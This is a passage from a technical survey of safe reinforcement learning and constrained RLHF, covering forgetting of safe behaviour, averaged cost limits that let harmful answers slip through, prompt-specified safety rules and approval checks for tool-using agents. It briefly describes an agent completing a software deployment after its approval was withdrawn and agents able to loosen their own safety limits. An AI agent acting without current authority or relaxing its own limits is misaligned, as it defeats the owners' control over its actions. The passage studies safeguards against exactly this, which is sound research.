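Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^\star$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, $F_i$ measures how strongly it affected the policy's choices in that task, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues added two variants. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with high costs.

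The table gives averages over five random seeds for the running robot and the arm. Forgetting is the performance the agent has lost when it returns to a task, as a fraction of what it had gained by learning that task. A negative value means the agent did better when it returned.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Arm: success | Arm: cost | Arm: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
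| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.24 | 89% | 112,210 | 0.44 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.59 | 85% | 68,818 | 0.56 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 0.28 | 12% | 55,758 | 0.03 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 0.24 | 1% | 18,057 | −0.62 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.24 | 88% | 130,253 | 0.37 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 667 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.18 | 14% | 25,014 | 0.07 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 0.22 | 79% | 126,259 | 0.51 |

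No method did well on everything. Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on the running robot, but its standard deviation of 452 makes its lead over CPO uncertain. Its lead was clearer on the four-legged robot, where its cost was 312 and that of the next best method, CPPO-PID, was 801. Experience replay ran out of memory on the other two environments.

These forgetting scores measure reward or success, so they do not show whether an agent forgot how to be safe. The cost just after a task change is better evidence. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, CPO's cost jumped, even though the rule about the mug was the same. That jump could reflect an unfamiliar movement, but the cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button task, which suggests that the agent had forgotten safe behaviour it had learned.

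Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to hit the mug, so this result does not show that Safe EWC can retain safe behavior while completing its tasks.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the running robot, the results matched those of ordinary EWC to the last digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest the penalty may have been too weak. A more likely explanation is that the recorded costs do not depend on the network's current weights, so adding them to the loss does not change its gradient.

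The agents in this study knew when a task had changed. Deployed agents would often have to detect the change themselves, and a mistake could make EWC protect the wrong weights. Recognising a familiar context might also help an agent recover its old safe behaviour, but the LILAC+ and forecasting papers did not measure forgetting.

### When the agent misreads the conditions

If the car in the fog misclassifies ice as dry road, it will drive at 20 metres per second, and a shield that uses the same estimate will allow this. It is usually better to assume the more dangerous condition when the road condition is uncertain, just as it is when the stage of a task is uncertain.

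In LILAC+, all three constraints use the same context estimate, so one error in it can loosen them all. Tomashevskiy accepts that the method's safety properties depend on accurate estimates and forecasts, and on a safe action being available. Chen and colleagues use a fixed model as a second check. It does not depend on the context estimate, so it can catch some errors, but it would not help on an icy road if it also assumed the road was dry.

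A range of plausible contexts offers more protection, but only if it includes the true one. If 3% of trips are icy, a forecast range could miss the ice on all of them and still be right on 97% of trips. A designer should therefore check how often the range is right in each dangerous condition, as well as overall.

### Letting an agent revise its own limits

An agent that can tighten its limits may also be able to loosen them, so a critic could reasonably prefer a crude fixed limit that no estimation error or run of good luck can change. The LILAC+ paper responds that the high-level goal stays fixed. The agent may change the gap it keeps, but it must still avoid collisions and limit its total risk.

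This reply answers part of the objection, because the agent cannot decide that a few collisions are acceptable in return for more reward. But a fixed goal only helps if the agent turns it into the right limits. The car that mistakes ice for a dry road still has the goal of avoiding collisions, but it drives too fast. The agent may learn from the mistake too late, since it may discover that its gap was too small only by nearly hitting something.

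A stronger safeguard is to let the agent tighten a limit but never loosen it beyond a value set by the designer. An error in the context can remove the extra caution, but it cannot make the limit looser than the designer's. The threshold in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint* works this way, and the budget rule in LILAC+ never allows more than an equal share of the remaining budget. The LILAC+ paper states no such bound for its gap thresholds.

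This safeguard works only if the designer's limit is suitable and a stricter limit is always safer. For the car in the fog, a limit of 20 metres per second is suitable on a dry road but gives no protection on ice. A stricter limit can also be less safe. In an example from Tomashevskiy's survey, a limit of 40 miles per hour, chosen for a test site, can be dangerous on a highway where other traffic is much faster. The agent may need a higher limit there. A designer could require a person to approve the increase, but the approval would have to come before the car joins the traffic.

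## Fixed and changing safety rules in language models

A language model can also have fixed or changing safety rules. A developer may want it never to explain how to make a nerve agent, while a company that deploys it may ban a topic it allowed last month. An agent built on the model may have permission to edit a file at one moment and not the next.

### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics only append that token to the text. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this mapping and assigns reward and cost after the last token, because the models that supply them score whole answers. One can also treat the whole answer as one action,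 so an episode has a single step.

The state contains all the text, so any rule about the text's content can be written as a function of the state and action. A rule about the outside world may not be, because the world can change while the text stays the same, as when a manager withdraws an approval by phone.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Each preference has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

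In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. The cost $c(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is positive if the cost model classifies the answer as harmful and negative if it classifies it as safe. The loss term for the safe and harmful labels treats $1/(1+e^{-c})$ as the probability of harm, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of 2 means 88%.

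Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer the model might give. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they trained with a limit on the average instead:

$$
\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.
$$

A learned multiplier enforces the limit in the usual way. The constraint is stationary within each round of training because the cost model and the limit stay fixed. But the team trained a new cost model for each of the three rounds, so the cost function changed between rounds.

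The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. The improvement wasn't due to the constraint alone, because from the second round the team also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers from the model and added them to the training data. In a separate comparison, seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the multiplier, though a weight between the ones tested might have done better. All of these results are for single answers, not longer conversations.

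### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of $-10$ and the other has a cost of 5. The average cost of $-2.5$ meets a limit of 0, even though the second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation".

The problem is worse here than for the vehicle in earlier sections. The vehicle's costs were never negative, so with a limit of 0 it could not break the rule even once. For a language model, zero is the middle of the scale, so the negative costs of very safe answers can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If safe answers have a cost of $-10$ and seriously harmful ones a cost of 20, a third of all answers can be seriously harmful and the model still meets a limit of 0.

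A limit on average cost lets a small gain in safety on one answer offset a large increase in the chance of harm from another. If a logistic function converts costs to probabilities of harm, lowering one answer's cost from $-5$ to $-10$ cuts its chance of harm from 0.7% to almost nothing. In the average, this offsets an increase in another answer's cost from 0 to 5, which raises its chance of harm from 50% to over 99%. Adding harmless prompts also loosens the limit on dangerous ones. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 0 and answers to ordinary questions have a cost of $-10$. Answers to dangerous requests can then average 10 if those requests make up half the prompts, and 90 if they make up only a tenth.

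One remedy is to average over the dangerous prompts alone. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that read images and text, sets one limit on the average probability of helping with harmful requests and another on the average probability of refusing benign ones. Probabilities cannot be negative, and good answers to benign requests no longer offset harmful answers. But a 5% limit would still allow the model to help fully with one harmful request in 20.

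*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that a model may appear to meet the average limit only because of a lucky sample. It adds a probabilistic guarantee that the model meets the limit. The guarantee applies only to the average, so safe responses can still compensate for unsafe ones.

### Limits on each prompt and on the worst answers

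Peng and colleagues return to the original goal of making every answer safe. Their algorithm, RePO, replaces the cost in the penalty with $[c(x,y)]_+$, which is 0 for a safe answer. The average of this quantity is 0 only if every answer is safe, so very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. In each batch, RePO trains the model on reward alone for safe answers and on a mixture of reward and cost for harmful ones. With any limit of zero, the weight on cost can only rise, so the algorithm caps it.

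The table gives the share of safe answers, first according to the cost model and then GPT-4. SACPO is another method with an average limit.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% / 23.7% | 41.6% / 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% / 51.2% | 76.7% / 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7% / 59.5% | 53.7% / 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% / 72.0% | 91.5% / 68.6% |

Safe RLHF also shows that a model can meet a limit on average cost and still often give harmful answers. Its Llama model had an average cost of $-6.92$, well within the limit, but the cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO was safer on both measures without making either model less helpful on average, but it was still far from making every answer safe. The cost model's figures probably overstate safety, since it also supplied the training signal. However, GPT-4 judged answers to different prompts,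 so overfitting does not explain the whole gap between the two measures.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They compare the trained model with a reference model at each quantile. Their method, RAD, adds up the amounts by which the trained model's quantiles are lower and requires a total of at least $\kappa$:

$$
\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl[Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr]_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.
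$$

The weights $w(q)$ can be equal or concentrated on the highest costs. If only the worst few per cent of answers receive weight, the method targets the conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier approach that applies the same measure to reward, maximising the average reward of the worst answers.

The RAD constraint ignores increases in cost at quantiles where the trained model is worse than the reference model. Suppose half the reference model's answers have cost 0 and half have cost 10, while half the trained model's answers have cost $-30$ and half have cost 20. With equal weights, the left side is $0.5 \times 30 = 15$, which satisfies the constraint for $\kappa = 10$, although the cost of the worst answers has doubled. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such increases vanish, and report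 that they typically do as training converges. Putting all the weight on the worst half of the answers would rule out this example.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained three times with each method. The cost model classified 93% of answers from Safe RLHF as safe, 97% from RAD with extra weight on the worst answers, and 92% from RAD with equal weights. So weighting the worst answers seems to matter more than switching from an average to a distribution. The weighted version of RAD was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, an independent judge preferred the weighted version's answers for harmlessness in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

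*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning on example answers instead of reinforcement learning, and sets a limit for every training example. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each safe one. Each example has its own multiplier, as each step of the vehicle's trip did, so an example whose limit is hard to meet gets more weight without adding weight to the others. Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, so the method can relax individual limits for a penalty. In tests on small language models, Hounie and colleagues report smaller violations in the worst cases and largely preserved performance. New prompts have no multipliers, so safety on them depends on how well the model generalises.

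As with rare collisions, all these methods work poorly on harms that the model rarely produces, because a limit on the worst answers can't apply to an answer that never appears in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore uses a learned sampler to find low-scoring answers, so the model trains more on its rare failures.

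### A budget for each answer

A limit can also apply while the model is writing. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sauté RL to text. A cost function scores partial answers, so each new piece of text can use up part of the safety budget. A search procedure, InferenceGuard, compares several continuations and uses a small trained network to estimate which will lead to good answers, without changing the language model itself.

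In a language model, including the remaining budget in the state adds no information, because the text so far determines every cost so far. But tracking the budget means the small network doesn't have to compute it from the text, and it lets a designer change the budget without changing the text.

Ji and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee of Sauté RL also holds for text generation. In their tests, InferenceGuard's answers were safe 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, but 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B. The theorem applies to a policy that solves the problem, and a search over a limited number of continuations may not find one. The theorem also guarantees safety only as the cost function measures it.

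### Rules written in the prompt

The methods described so far build one standard of harm into the cost function, but a games studio may want violent scenes that a school would not. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, train one model to follow any safety specification given in its system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before the user's text. The studio's specification might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

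If $g$ is the written rule and $c_g$ the cost it implies, define

$$
\tilde c\bigl((x,g),y\bigr) = c_g(x,y).
$$

The rule is now part of the state, like the hospital robot's stage label, so "obey the specification in the prompt" is a stationary constraint. It resembles the instruction to obey the posted speed limit. Unlike an episode number, a new rule shares words and ideas with old ones, so a model may be able to follow a rule it has never seen.

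To teach this, Zhang and colleagues paired each training prompt with several specifications. They gave every answer a small error for each risk it contained that the specification allowed, a medium error for not answering and a large error for each forbidden risk. If these errors are 0.1, 1 and 3, a graphic battle scene scores 0.1 when the specification allows violence and 3 when it does not, while a refusal scores 1 either way. The model should therefore write the scene when violence is allowed and refuse when it is not. The training used 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers and consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation learns from fixed pairs without generating new answers, so the training was not reinforcement learning in the sense of Safe RLHF.

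The test on unseen rules used specifications involving weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as judged by GPT-4o. Each cell gives the share of answers that were helpful and obeyed the rule, then the share that were helpful but broke it.

| Method | Rules seen in training | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and five examples in the prompt, no training | 28.6% / 1.8% | 20.2% / 3.0% |
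| Trained to follow rules | 52.0% / 5.2% | 42.8% / 8.0% |
| Trained, then filters its own answers | 45.5% / 3.0% | 36.6% / 4.0% |

Training carried over to the unseen rules, where it more than doubled the share of useful permitted answers but also raised the share of violations from 3.0% to 8.0%. Much of that rise came from answering more often, since 16% of helpful answers under unseen rules broke the rule after training, compared with 13% without it. The paper's headline score rose from 0.141 to 0.293, but it is calculated by adding helpful permitted answers and subtracting helpful forbidden ones. More permitted answers can therefore offset more violations, just as harmless answers can offset harmful ones under a limit on average harm.

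Most of these specifications were template sentences listing allowed risks. A harder test used five detailed specifications that people wrote for realistic settings, with 40 prompts each. Human judges found 77.0% of the trained model's answers helpful and permitted, and 8.0% helpful but forbidden. For a comparison model given the specification and examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%.

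*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to score answers against a supplied specification. The training data include a positive and a negative specification for each conversation, so the model cannot score answers from the conversation alone. Reinforcement learning with this reward model reportedly balanced safety and helpfulness better than fixed alternatives did.

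Other researchers train a guard, a separate model that judges text or actions. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a guard to reason about policies in its prompt. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) picks the relevant policy from a library, reads it in full and judges a record of an agent's actions. Training shuffles the policies, changes their identifiers and adds decoys, which makes it harder for the guard to succeed by memorising labels.

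### Permissions that change during a task

Agents that use tools can lose permission for an action without doing anything themselves, a problem that does not arise with single answers. For example, an agent may be allowed to edit a file only after the file's owner approves, and the owner can withdraw approval at any time. A two-stage automaton, with the stages "approved" and "not approved", describes this rule. The owner's decisions change the stage, whereas the disinfected robot changed stage through its own movements.

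If the withdrawal of permission appears in the text an agent reads, the agent has the information it needs to stop, and training can help it do so. If the withdrawal is recorded only in a separate approval system, the text is the same whether or not the agent still has permission, so no policy that depends on the text alone can be right in both cases. The agent, or something outside it, then has to look up the current status.

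*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment and then loses its only approval. The deployment still succeeds, without authority, because the software and the target have not changed. The paper also examines 17 security advisories for three products. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change such as a rewritten script or a tighter policy. In the other 12, an action exceeded the scope of its approval even though nothing had changed since the approval was given, so more current information alone would not have prevented it.

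The status can still change in the short gap between looking it up and acting. The paper's monitor, CommitGate, closes this gap at the component that makes an action permanent. When separate systems control the approval and the file, the approval system issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works only once, and expires if unused. The same operation writes the change and uses up the reservation.

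*FAVA* (2026) also puts the decision to allow an action outside the agent. A language model translates the task into a structured list of permissions, but a separate formal check authorises each action. New events during the task require another check before any action with lasting effects.

Few published results seem to exist on training agents to handle changing safety rules, and most of the recent work relies on checks at run time. An experiment could grant and withdraw approval at random moments during training, so that the agent could not learn to associate permission with a particular step. If approval always lasted until the end of the task in training, the agent would have no reason to check again whether it still had approval.

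### Responding to a new rule

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant may discuss doses of a drug, and a regulator then bans such discussion. The hospital could have the model retrained, add the ban to the prompt, or check the assistant's responses before they are sent.

Retraining builds the rule into the model, so it applies even when the prompt leaves it out. *PolicyAlign* (2026) makes this easier by training directly from a policy document. A teacher model reads the policy, and a student model learns to behave the same way without reading it. But the old rule stays in force until the new model is ready, and other hospitals that share the model get the ban too. Training on a new task may also erase safe behaviour learned earlier, as happened with the robot arm that knocked over the mug again.

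A prompted rule takes effect at once and can apply to one hospital alone, but the model may not follow it, as the 8.0% of forbidden answers under unseen rules shows. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also remove the rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the model's provider review each specification and never give end users direct access to the controllable model. Some systems fetch rules only when they seem relevant, so they can also fail by not fetching a rule that applies. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) stores an agent's lessons about permissions outside the model and can change them after each episode, but the agent uses a lesson in a later episode only if the retrieval step selects it.

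An external check works even when the model doesn't follow the rule, and it can use facts the model doesn't have. But it protects only the actions that pass through it, and it can classify them wrongly. It can look up a file permission, but to check a drug dose in a paragraph of advice it must interpret language, and it will make some of the same mistakes as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, having the trained model filter its own answers reduced violations of unseen rules from 8.0% to 4.0%, but also reduced helpful permitted answers from 42.8% to 36.6%.

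Methods that steer a model's output during generation, without changing the model itself, fall between these options. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, sets the trade-off between reward and cost during generation instead of training. A hospital could use this approach to set a stricter limit on a harm the cost model already measures, but banning a new kind of content would first require a new cost model.

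The hospital could combine these approaches by adding the ban to the prompt today, checking outgoing messages for the drug's name, and asking for the rule in the next round of training if the ban turns out to be permanent. If a permission can lapse within minutes, retraining is far too slow and a prompt written at the start of the task may already be out of date, so the permission has to be checked when the agent acts.
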